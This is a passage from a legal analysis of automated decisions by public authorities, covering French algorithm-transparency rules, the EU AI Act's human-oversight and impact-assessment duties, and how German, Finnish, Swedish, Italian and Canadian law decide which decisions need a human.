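| Publish online the rules of its main algorithms (Article L. 312-1-3) | Authorities with more than 50 full-time staff | No penalty |
| Release the source code on request (Article L. 300-2) | Anyone may ask | A commission gives a non-binding opinion, after which the applicant can go to court |

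In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10*, the government proposed the rule that makes a decision void if it lacks the notice. It explained that the code covers many decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and that the notice could count as a substantial safeguard only for solely automated decisions. An authority that classifies its decisions as partly automated therefore avoids both nullity and the ban on sensitive data. It must still give the notice and the explanation, so a French tenant in this position is better off than she would be under the GDPR alone.

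The nullity rule has applied since 1 July 2020, according to a written question in the Assemblée nationale. The deputy who asked it complained that decisions on family benefits still seemed to carry no notice. If so, any of those decisions made by software alone were in principle void, including those that awarded money. Where the nullity rule does not apply, a missing notice may have no effect. In a case against Lyon, apparently lodged in 2018, the parking-charge tribunal (Tribunal du stationnement payant) held that the lack of a notice did not affect the charge.

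### Three systems that are hard to classify

If the housing-benefit office trains a neural network on 10,000 past decisions about the hardship supplement and then freezes it, the bar on self-learning systems does not apply, because the network does not change while in use. Paragraph 69 is harder to satisfy because it requires the office to define the rule in advance. The office chose the training data and the inputs, but the training process produced the rule that links those inputs to a result. One could argue that the office defined the rule by adopting the finished network, just as a minister can adopt a table that an adviser has drawn up, although the minister, unlike the office, can read what is being adopted.

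The duty to explain is harder to meet. The code requires the authority to tell the person which parameters and weights it applied to their case. The ombudsman cites the lawyer Winston Maxwell, who expects the exact weighting in a machine-learning model to "remain a mystery" and only approximations to be available. A printout of a million numbers would not be intelligible to the tenant. The office could instead tell her that one more month of arrears would have brought her €100, but that explanation gives little detail. A large network therefore probably cannot lawfully be the sole basis for a decision.

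A small learned model has a much better chance of meeting the conditions. Suppose training produces a score that gives 10 points for each month of arrears and 15 for each child, and the office pays the supplement to tenants who score at least 40. A tenant with two months of arrears and one child scores 35, so she is refused, and the office can show her the sum in its letter.

The Conseil's wording allows an algorithm to revise its rules if the controller controls and validates the revision, so much depends on what that validation involves. Suppose a model is retrained every month, and a manager approves the new version because it gets 9,500 of 10,000 test cases right, compared with 9,400 for the old one. If each case has only two possible answers, the versions disagree in at least 100 cases, and in as many as 1,100 if they make entirely different mistakes. A manager who sees only the two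 totals does not know how the rules have changed, so it is hard to say that the manager has mastery of the algorithm.

To validate the model properly, the office would have to examine the cases in which the result changed and find out why. It would also have to keep every version, because a tenant refused in March is entitled to an explanation of the March model. This is possible, but it is considerable work to repeat twelve times a year.

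An administration may use a language model (software that produces text in response to instructions) to draft refusals. If a fixed formula has already determined the refusal and the model only writes the letter, the decision rests on the formula, although the letter may give the wrong reasons for it. If the model reads the file and proposes the refusal itself, whether the decision is fully automated depends on how the official who signs it reviews it. The ombudsman does not count nominal review as human intervention, so a refusal signed after only nominal review is fully automated and Article 47 applies.

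Such a system would probably fail several of the conditions. Tenants' letters often mention illness, which is sensitive data, and the office can't explain in detail why the model proposed a refusal. If a supplier updates the model without the office's approval, the office also loses control over how the model changes. If an official really examined each file, the decision would fall outside Article 47, but the code would still require the office to explain the model's contribution. The ombudsman doubts that learning algorithms can be explained well enough to meet this duty, even when they are only part of the basis for a decision, and asks the government to determine which systems can.

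The French state already has a language-model assistant called Albert. At the time of the ombudsman's report, only staff could use it, and they used it to search for rules, write summaries and answer the public's questions, not to decide cases.

### Later decisions of the Conseil

The Conseil constitutionnel's file of case law lists two further rulings on algorithms from the following two years. Decision 2019-796 DC, of December 2019, concerned a trial that let the authorities collect and analyse content accessible online to detect tax fraud. The Conseil largely upheld the trial. The ombudsman reports that the Conseil found officials would have to corroborate and add to the results, so they would assess each person's situation individually and could not rely on the software alone.

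In April 2020, the Conseil ruled on a student union's challenge to Parcoursup, the national platform for university admissions (decision 2020-834 QPC). Universities rank the applications they receive, often with a local algorithm, and a special provision exempts them from some of the duties to disclose it. The Conseil accepted the exemption because it protects the secrecy of the selection committees' deliberations. It also held that a university may not decide on an application by algorithm alone, since the committee and then the head of the institution must assess the applicant's merits. After the admissions round, universities must publish the criteria they used and state how far they relied on algorithms.

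In decision 2023-850 DC of May 2023, the Conseil constitutionnel upheld a trial of video analysis for the 2024 Olympic Games. Software searched camera images for listed events, such as abandoned luggage, a fire or a person on the ground, and alerted staff. The statute barred individual decisions based solely on an alert. The Conseil also relied on people keeping permanent control over how the systems were developed, used and changed, which resembles the mastery requirement of 2018.

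In all three cases the Conseil treated the algorithm as an aid to people, so it never had to apply the full set of 2018 conditions. As a court that reviews legislation, it relied on what the statutes required officials to do rather than on evidence of what they did. The rulings are therefore weak evidence that officials carry out the required assessment.

Two decisions in 2025 went against the government but add little to the 2018 conditions. The SAF (2025), a lawyers' union, reports that the Conseil struck down the use of algorithmic surveillance against organised crime in a law on drug trafficking. That dispute concerned surveillance, not who decides a case. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, a parliamentary question by the deputy Bouloux, states that the Conseil also rejected an extension of the Olympic video trial until 2027. The campaign group La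 Quadrature du Net (2025) reports that it did so on procedural grounds, because the amendment had no link, even an indirect one, with the transport bill to which the government had attached it.

### Do authorities comply?

In a 2024 report, the ombudsman doubts whether the people in the Parcoursup procedure can do what the Conseil assumed. In 2018 the University of Paris I received 14,777 applications for its law degree alone, and selection committees have about a month. Ten people working seven hours a day for twenty days would have less than six minutes per applicant, even if only one person read each file. A senator said in 2019 that the first algorithmic ranking at another university, Paris Descartes, eliminated a large share of the files. The ombudsman sees no human intervention in those cases.

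The report's clearest case is Affelnet, the procedure that assigns pupils to upper secondary schools. Officially, an algorithm only assists an education inspector, who is advised by a commission. In 2021, a girl with good marks got none of her choices in the first round. Her parents asked for the data behind the decision and found her school results recorded as zero. The education authority replied that a zero could mean an exemption or an absence, but nobody had checked. It also gave the ombudsman no evidence that the commission had considered her case. The ombudsman concluded that the decision had been fully automated.

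The report draws on only this complaint about Affelnet, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The ombudsman suspects that the problem affects many pupils, and notes that people usually contest the result of a decision because they cannot see how an authority reached it. The girl's parents could correct the mistake only after they had seen the data, which shows the value of disclosure.

Disclosure is patchy. The ombudsman cites observers who consider that the duty to publish the rules of the main algorithms has been ignored since 2016, with a few exceptions. The ombudsman recommends a penalty for non-compliance. Odap, an observatory that compiles an inventory of public algorithms with volunteers, has since told the Assemblée nationale that these algorithms remain opaque despite France's pioneering legislation.

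The bar on secret algorithms may matter most for family benefits. The national fund, Cnaf, assigns each recipient a risk score that helps select whom to check for errors and fraud. The commission on access to documents refused to release the current model, because people could use it to avoid checks, but allowed the release of the variables used in older models. Officially, the score does not determine any decision. The ombudsman has asked whether that position is still tenable after the SCHUFA ruling. If this score also counts as a solely automated decision, Cnaf cannot keep the model behind it secret.

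Campaigners have taken Cnaf to court over the system. In its pleadings, La Quadrature du Net (2026) objects that Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of the current source code on 20 January 2026, five days after publishing material on its website. The ombudsman has also intervened in the case.

The ombudsman recommends setting binding criteria for human intervention before a system goes into use, to stop authorities from presenting automated decisions as human ones. If that proves impossible, the ombudsman suggests considering a test proposed by the legal scholar Liane Huttner. Under this test, the rules for solely automated decisions would apply if the algorithm's result is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision by itself, whether or not an official signs it. The test would cover a clerk who approves 300 refusals a day, without anyone having to prove what she was thinking.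 It would also cover an official who carefully checks a finished calculation. In social services, where files often contain health data, the ban on using sensitive data in solely automated decisions could then make the software unlawful.

Five deputies proposed a different remedy in February 2026, during the debate on a bill against tax and benefit fraud. Their *Amendement n° 303* (William, Baptiste and colleagues, 2026) would have required prior human control of any algorithm used as the basis for an unfavourable decision in the anti-fraud programme. The 2018 conditions require a person only on appeal. Nobody moved the amendment, and the bill became *Loi no 2026-534 du 25 juin 2026* (2026).

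## What does the EU AI Act require of the people who oversee public-sector systems?

The adopted text of the AI Act, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. People must be able to supervise these systems while they are in use, correct their output and stop them. The Act regulates AI systems much as the EU regulates other products. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market. The deployer, such as a benefits office, has fewer duties.

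### Which public systems are high-risk?

For the Act's oversight requirements to apply, the software must first be an AI system, which the Act defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by people. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover the formula used to refuse our tenant her €40 a month, or the software of the Finnish agency Kela, which uses no machine-learned rules. Article 22 of the GDPR may well cover both.

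Some software with hand-written rules can still qualify as AI under the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, includes expert and knowledge-based systems in a list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify AI systems.

Annex III of the Act then lists the high-risk uses. These matter most for public authorities:

- deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them (recital 58 mentions housing assistance);
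- admitting people to schools and universities, assigning them to one, or marking their work;
- assessing evidence in criminal investigations, or the risk that someone will offend;
- examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits;
- helping courts to research facts and law and apply the law to a case;
- identifying people remotely by their face or other bodily features.

Tax assessment is not on the list. Under Recital 59, systems for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities should not count as law-enforcement systems either. An AI system that assessed income tax would therefore normally not be subject to the oversight duties, although a tax assessment can cost someone far more than a refused housing benefit.

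### How a system can leave the category

Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A listed system always remains high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their finances, health or behaviour.

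Suppose a housing-benefit office buys a system that sorts incoming letters into applications, appeals and changes of address. This system can fall outside the high-risk category because it performs a narrow procedural task and has no influence on who gets money. The office also buys a model that uses a tenant's debts, age and payment history to estimate how likely she is to lose her home, and proposes a hardship supplement. This model stays high-risk because it profiles the tenant, even if the supplier calls its task "preparatory".

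The provider makes this assessment itself. Before it sells the system, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the documentation. In 2026 the EU shortened the register entry. Providers still have to name the condition they rely on, but no longer have to summarise their reasons, so outsiders will find it harder to check doubtful claims.

Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, see a gap in the other direction, because the high-risk duties do not automatically apply to a system that falls outside the category but turns out to have severe effects on people's rights. The letter sorter could have such effects if it filed an appeal as a change of address and nobody noticed until the deadline had passed.

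General-purpose language models raise a different problem because their providers sell them for almost any use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. If the provider has consistently excluded such uses and a public office has the model assess hardship claims anyway, the office may become the provider under Article 25, with all the design duties. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was collecting comments on them until 23 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026).

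### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the software, where technically feasible, and can leave others to the deployer, but it must identify those before it sells the system. How much oversight is necessary depends on the system's risks, context and autonomy.

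Article 14(4) then lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". For the hardship model, they might look like this:

1. **Understand and monitor.** The overseer knows what the model can and can't do, for example that it has seen few self-employed tenants, and can spot anomalies such as a sudden rise in refusals.
2. **Stay aware of automation bias.** She knows that people tend to over-rely on a machine's output, especially when it recommends a decision that they then take.
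3. **Interpret the output.** She can tell that "risk 0.3" means that about 30 in 100 similar tenants lost their homes, if that is what it means.
4. **Disregard it.** She can decide not to use the model in a particular case, or override or reverse its result.
5. **Stop the system.** She can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The second item is a modest requirement, because an overseer can know about automation bias and still follow the machine. Kastanas and Pavlidis think the article requires more than formal or symbolic oversight, and that overseers need adequate documentation and support to challenge a result. Their reading fits the word "effectively". But Article 14 is addressed to the provider and concerns what the system makes possible, so the provider has complied if the override works, even if nobody at the office uses it.

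### Two people for a face match

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a station camera with a database of wanted persons. Article 14(5), as published by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy, forbids the deployer to act or make any decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

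Checking "separately" matters because it helps keep the two people's mistakes independent. If each checker misses one false match in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred gets past both. If the second checker can see that the first has approved the match, the figure may be much closer to one in ten. The two checkers only confirm who the person is, and Article 14(5) does not require anyone to consider what should happen to her next.

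EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate. Public authorities are most likely to use remote biometric identification in these fields, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Even with an exemption, Articles 5(3) and 26(10) prohibit decisions with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of remote biometric identification for law enforcement, whether the search is live or uses recorded images.

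### What the public authority must do

Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses a risk. It must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need.

The Act directly covers two of the four things that meaningful human involvement requires, authority and competence, and it makes the provider supply much of the third, information. It does not mention the fourth, time, so the office could give one overseer 300 cases a day or 30,000. Arguably, the "support" that the Act requires includes enough colleagues to share the work. The provider's instructions might also set a limit, such as 40 overrides or reviews per person per day, which the office would then have to respect. But a provider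 that wants to sell a labour-saving system has little reason to set such a limit.

Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most of the systems listed in Annex III. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, who the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them, how human oversight will work, and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. Kastanas and Pavlidis note that many member states do not usually require such an assessment in advance.

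The authority must notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results, but it does not need approval. In 2026 the EU let deployers refer to or reuse parts of the impact assessment they already carry out under the GDPR. This saves work, but a document about data protection may contain little about whether one overseer can handle 10,000 cases.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a public office bases the decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if an official took the decision, which partly closes the gap that the GDPR leaves in such cases. EU or national law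 can restrict the right.

She has no comparable individual right to competent oversight. If she suspects that the overseers are untrained, she can complain to the market surveillance authority. The Act lets member states decide how far public authorities can be fined. Unlike the French rule on missing notices, the Act does not make a decision void because oversight was missing.

### A person who can intervene need not decide

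Suppose the hardship model decides 10,000 applications a year by itself. Two trained officials monitor its refusal rate and look at unusual cases, and they can reverse any decision or switch the model off. They never open our tenant's file. This arrangement can comply with Articles 14 and 26, because the Act requires that a human be able to intervene without requiring a human to take the decision. Article 26(11) obliges deployers to inform people when a listed high-risk system "makes" or helps to make decisions about them, so the legislature evidently expected some systems to decide.

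The GDPR still applies to the same office, which would need an authorising statute that gives the tenant the right to human intervention on request. The AI Act also requires oversight of the system, but it does not require a person to become involved in her case any earlier.

Recital 61 goes further for courts. AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". No recital contains a similar sentence about benefits, visas or school places. Recital 61 also does not cover an official who decides an administrative appeal, because she works for the authority and is not a judge.

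The sentence about courts is also weaker than it looks, because it appears in a recital, recital 61. Like the GDPR's recital 71, it can help courts to interpret an article but creates no duty of its own. Recital 71 could at least clarify the GDPR's vague phrase "suitable measures", whereas the AI Act has less text for recital 61 to clarify. Annex III refers to systems that "assist" a judicial authority, which suggests that the legislature was not thinking of systems that replace judges. But no article of the Act requires a judge to decide, and the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 does not include automated judgments. Anyone challenging an automated judgment would probably do better to rely on the right to a fair trial.

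### Does oversight protect people more than a required decision?

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two positions a person can have in a decision process. At a "gate", no decision goes out until she has contributed. At a "switch", the system issues decisions by default, and she can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux read the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a gate, and Article 14 of the AI Act as requiring a switch that works.

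They argue that requiring a person's approval guarantees very little about the person who gives it. A clerk who approves every refusal catches no mistakes, even though each decision formally requires her. They define human oversight as requiring a person who is systematically prepared, can consciously monitor the system and can intervene to substantially reduce its risks. Good oversight may therefore protect people better than a decision that is human in name only.

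Suppose the model refuses 10,000 tenants a year, and in 200 of these cases it mistakenly treats holiday payments as regular income. The office's staff thoroughly examine 300 refusals chosen at random. On average, they will find the mistake six times, and the chance of missing it altogether is well under 1%. They can then have the model corrected for everyone. A clerk who spent 90 seconds approving each refusal might have approved all 200 without noticing that they had anything in common.

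But this compares good oversight with bad decision-making. After SCHUFA, an authority can no longer count on a nominal review to keep it outside Article 22. Oversight can also become nominal if the overseer watches a screen that rarely shows anything alarming. Baum and Laux themselves cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation* for the point that such a person has to stay vigilant without the engagement of doing the work.

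A gate also gives the office a practical reason to keep people in place. If it dismisses everyone at the gate, applications pile up, tenants complain and it has to hire somebody. A switch gives it no such reason, because refusals still go out on time without the overseers, and people outside the office may not notice they are gone.

Sampling also does little for a tenant with an unusual problem. If only one of the 10,000 refusals is wrong, because that tenant is about to lose her home for a reason the model was not trained on, her file has a 3% chance of being among the 300. A competent official who had to decide each case would at least see the tenant's file. If staff review the sample a month after the letters go out, they improve later decisions, but they help the tenants already refused only if the office reopens their cases.

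Oversight can be better at finding recurring errors, while having a human actually make the decision is better for cases that the system's designers did not foresee. A public body could use both. Baum and Laux propose layers of oversight, in which someone independent of the front-line official looks for patterns across cases, partly because an official who works with the system every day may become less critical of it. But Article 14 is a limited basis for a guaranteed minimum of human authority, because it protects the power to interrupt a machine, and a public body can comply with it while humans decide fewer cases every year.

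### What applies, and when

The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them by sixteen months because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, on 16 June. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

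| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibited practices; duties on staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including Articles 14, 26 and 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market or in use |
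| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the EU's large IT systems, such as the travel-authorisation scheme ETIAS, if in service before 2 August 2027 |

An older high-risk system normally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If the housing-benefit office starts using its hardship model in November 2027, it can run the model for more than two and a half years without the oversight that Article 14 requires. The recitals to the 2026 amendments extend this exemption to other copies of the same model. A second city could buy the unchanged software in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, because the first city had it before the cutoff.

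The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled. But it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. The transitional rule also exempts operators of systems in use before that date. A tenant who invoked Article 86 in October 2026 would therefore probably lose and have to rely on the GDPR or national law instead.

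The ban on adverse police decisions based solely on live biometric identification already applies. So does the duty on AI literacy, but the EU weakened it in July 2026. Providers and deployers originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development, and under the new text they need not guarantee "any specific level" for any individual. Until the duty to appoint competent overseers takes effect, an authority can put staff with very little training in charge of a listed high-risk system without breaching the AI Act, as long as it has taken some measures to improve their AI literacy.

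## How do other national laws decide which public decisions need a human?

Article 22 of the GDPR lets national legislatures authorise automated decisions, and the AI Act does not reserve any benefits office decision for a human, so much of the choice falls to national law. The French conditions mostly concern how an authority may automate. Germany, Finland, Italy and Canada have each used a different test for which decisions need a person, while Sweden permits automation in general.

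| Country | Provision | In force since | Main test | Software may decide | A person must decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | § 35a, Administrative Procedure Act | 2017 | Discretion | A broadcasting-fee notice | A planning decision |
| Finland | Section 53e, Administrative Procedure Act | 2023 | Technology, and the need for individual assessment | An award of child benefit | Whether a tenant faces hardship |
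| Sweden | Section 28, Administrative Procedure Act | 2018 | None | Any decision, as far as this section goes | None under this section |
| Italy | Council of State rulings; Article 14, Law 132 | 2019; 2025 | Human responsibility | A proposed ranking of applicants | The ranking that the authority issues |
| Canada | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | 2019 | Severity of effect | A small, easily corrected payment | Ending a disability pension, probably |

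### Discretion

Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, in Lexmea's online edition), an authority may issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether someone meets a vague condition, such as being suited to a post, with only limited review by the courts. The rule took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the public law scholars Ludwigs and Velling.

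The broadcasting fee is a flat charge per home, so a notice demanding it requires little judgment. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* lets the broadcasters issue such notices automatically, again on the condition that no discretion exists. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, add motor vehicle registration but report only a few examples in practice. Planning decisions do not meet the no-discretion condition because the authority has to balance competing interests.

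A decision without discretion can still be hard to program. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a "prevailing public interest". In law this phrase has one correct application, which a court can review in full, but an algorithm cannot work it out. Some scholars therefore want to limit § 35a to simple decisions, although nothing in its legislative history supports that reading. A rule like § 35a would not have stopped the housing-benefit software from misapplying "regular income", since the phrase gave the office no free choice.

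A companion rule to § 35a might have helped the tenant. It requires an authority that uses automated decisions to consider facts a person reports if they matter to her case and the automated procedure would miss them. A bill in the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, copied both provisions from the federal Act. Under the companion rule, the office could not lawfully have ignored the tenant's holiday payment if she had mentioned it when she applied.

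Galetta and Hofmann, in *Evolving AI-based Automation*, think that no clear line can be drawn between discretionary and other decisions, because programmers build interpretation and discretionary choices into the software before any case arrives. They criticise Norway, where software already handles most applications for housing benefit, for apparently trying to use such a line. Their objection is strong for terms like "regular income". But a blurred line can still sort many cases correctly, since charging a flat broadcasting fee clearly involves less discretion than deciding where to build a motorway.

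An authority can also try to remove its own discretion through internal guidelines. The housing-benefit office might, for example, fix the hardship supplement at €100 for two months of arrears. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call such self-binding guidelines a borderline case. They think automation may also be lawful where the facts leave only one acceptable outcome, but a guideline sets the outcome before anyone knows the facts of the case.

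Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act covers only full automation, so it is simpler to keep a clerk involved than to automate a decision fully. German law has no strong barriers to software that prepares or recommends decisions, and such software has spread while full automation under § 35a has remained rare. Parliament can also override the rule in any field, because more specific statutes take precedence over the Act.

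The discretion test blocks some harmless automation too. If a statute provides that a library "may" waive a €5 late fee, software that waived it for everyone who returned the book within a week would be exercising discretion. Readers would get their money back sooner and no one would lose a right, but the test requires a person to make each decision unless the legislature rewrites the statute.

According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars tend to regard an automated decision that lacks the required legal basis as unlawful but not void, and the breach may be irrelevant. The defect is more serious if software exercised discretion that belonged to an official, and the decision may then be void.

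German tax and social security law has looser rules. § 155(4) of the Tax Code and § 31a of the Tenth Book of the Social Code allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, points out that these provisions let the administration choose whether to automate fully. Housing benefit belongs to social law, so a German counterpart of our office would follow § 31a.

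A tax return goes to an official if a computerised risk system flags it, the office picks it for a random check, or the taxpayer requests this in a special field of the return. The field is a good idea because it means a person looks at the case before the decision instead of after it. The Social Code does not specify a comparable way to make this request.

The risk system's criteria are confidential. If the tax office changed the system's settings to flag 1% of 100,000 returns instead of 5%, officials would see 4,000 fewer cases. This would require no change in the law, and the taxpayers concerned would have no way of noticing.

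Most German states have copied § 35a, but Bavaria left out its restrictions in a 2022 statute. Bavarian authorities must instead check their algorithms regularly and offer advice and hearings in non-digital form. At federal level, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), a government bill from January, amended other parts of the Act but not § 35a. Both chambers had approved the resulting law by June. The Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026) announces another bill to reform the Act. The government wants to bring that bill to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026.

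### Technology

An amendment to Finland's Administrative Procedure Act took effect on 1 May 2023. Under section 53e, an authority may automate a decision if the case needs no individual assessment, or if a person has already made that assessment. The software must follow rules that people drew up in advance. Anyone who does not get what they asked for must also be able to request a free review.

The benefits agency Kela publishes its list of automated decisions under this law. The law can allow automation even when a case involves discretion, as long as a person has exercised that discretion first.

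The technology test is fairly easy to apply, because an inspector can check the rules and who wrote them. The EU's Court of Justice used a similar test for airline passenger data in 2022. According to Galetta and Hofmann, it held that the use of pre-determined criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change those criteria without human intervention or review. They doubt that this remark was essential to the judgment, and they would still allow machine learning if people can review what it does. Finland is stricter, because it excludes even a model that no longer changes if the model's rules came from training.

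Suppose an office trains a model on 10,000 past decisions, converts it into 400 if/then rules and asks a lawyer to sign them. If she understands each rule and rejects the bad ones, people have arguably set the rules with the model's help. But if she has only an afternoon to review all 400, her approval is a formality, like that of a clerk who confirms 300 refusals a day. The rules then come from the model, even though the office can show an inspector her signature.

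An office could also use a learned model to choose which claims to investigate and leave the decisions to hand-written rules. The restriction concerns how the authority decides a case, so this model would probably fall outside it, even if every claim it chose came from one group of tenants.

The authority also judges in advance which circumstances need individual assessment. Galetta and Hofmann consider the "indubitable" automated decision an illusion in public law. The same doubt could be raised about Kela's automatic refusal of social assistance when bank statements are missing, though they do not discuss Kela.

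Finnish law rules out some useful automation. For example, a trained model might approve obvious hardship claims within a minute, pass every other claim to a caseworker, and make fewer mistakes than caseworkers do. It still could not replace the human assessment, even though it would never refuse anyone.

### General permission

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, which parliament passed in 2017, lets an authority make a decision through one official, through several together, or automatically. The section does not distinguish between decisions that apply fixed rules and those that require discretion, between old and new technology, or between small and serious effects. Municipalities needed a change to a separate local-government law to automate decisions, and that change took effect in July 2022.

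The limits on Swedish automation come from other rules, such as the duties to investigate a case and to give reasons. Software could easily meet these duties when applying the housing-benefit formula, but less easily when deciding on the hardship supplement, because the authority would have to find out whether the tenant is about to lose her home. These limits depend on what software can do, so Swedish law will permit more automation as software improves, even if no one amends it.

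Sweden's section 28 contains no restriction for an administration to evade, and it blocks no useful automation. Its weakness is that parliament gave permission once, for every field, so an agency that wants to extend automation from student grants to more sensitive decisions needs no further parliamentary approval under the section. Under Germany's § 35a, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain, the legislator rather than the administration identifies which procedures are suitable for automation.

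The general permission may also fail to meet the requirements of EU law. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a law that authorises automated decisions must provide for human intervention by the authority. The Swedish Act obliges authorities to correct clearly wrong decisions in some circumstances, but section 28 itself does not guarantee that a person will reconsider the tenant's decision.

Austria's general procedure law, by contrast, requires an authorised official to approve written decisions. The Austrian Parliament has published a draft law that would permit fully automated decisions in general administrative procedure and in administrative penalty cases.

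### Human responsibility

Italy's rule began with a dispute about teachers. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used software to assign thousands of them to posts across the country. Some were sent to distant provinces and could not find out why. They sued, and their cases reached the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court.

In April 2019 (judgment 2270) the Council welcomed automation for large numbers of routine decisions without discretion, but ruled for the teachers because nobody could explain how the software had placed them. In December (judgment 8472 and two parallel ones) it no longer limited algorithms to decisions without discretion, but required the decision process to include a human contribution that could check, confirm or refute the automatic result. The Council based this requirement on Article 22 of the GDPR and called it the principle that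 an algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision.

Article 14 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, makes a similar idea a statutory rule for AI. Public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and the person who decides remains solely responsible for them. An AI system may propose a ranking of applicants for council flats, but an official must issue it. The law adopts the AI Act's definition of AI, so a hand-written benefit formula probably falls outside Article 14 and remains subject to the 2019 principle.

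The easiest way to comply on paper is to put an official's name on every decision. The clerk with 90 seconds for each refusal can be legally responsible for all 300 that she approves in a day. Galetta and Hofmann point out that such an official often cannot repeat the investigation by hand, and would seldom have the time if she could. Departing from the recommendation also creates extra work, which encourages her to do it only in exceptional cases. Her discretion can then become what they call "illusory", although the decision is formally hers.

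Responsibility may still make some officials more careful, since they could have to answer for a mistake. But it can also put the blame on someone who had no realistic chance of finding the mistake. Article 14 does require technical, organisational and training measures, but public bodies are expected to pay for them out of their existing budgets, so few are likely to hire more reviewers.

Italy's rule also blocks automation that is plainly in people's interest. Taken literally, Article 14 would not let an AI system extend a disabled driver's parking permit on a Sunday evening, even if the system were allowed only to approve requests. The driver would have to wait until Monday for an official to approve the extension.

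### Severity of effect

Canada's Treasury Board issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019 and revised it again in June 2025. It binds federal departments but is not a statute, so the government can change it without a vote in Parliament. Before a department uses a system to make or support decisions about people, it must answer a questionnaire about the system, the decision, the data and the likely effects. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels.

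Effects range from small, brief and reversible at Level I to very serious and irreversible at Level IV. Software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The immigration department placed its system for sorting visitor-visa applications at Level II. The system can approve the eligibility of routine applicants, but officers decide on refusals.

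The department scores its own system, so it has some discretion over the result. Level II ends at 50% of the maximum score. If the department earns at least 80% of the points available for the listed precautions, it may reduce its score by 15%. A system with a score of 58% would drop to about 49% and move from Level III to Level II. The precautions may well make the system safer, but they do not make the effects of a wrong refusal any less serious, and the deduction can remove the requirement that a human decide.

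Giving a whole system a single level also ignores differences between the people it affects. Losing €40 a month is modest and reversible for most tenants, but it might lead to eviction for a tenant already in arrears. The department would have to rate the scheme before it knew who would apply, and if it based the rating on the typical tenant, the tenants most at risk would still get an automated decision.

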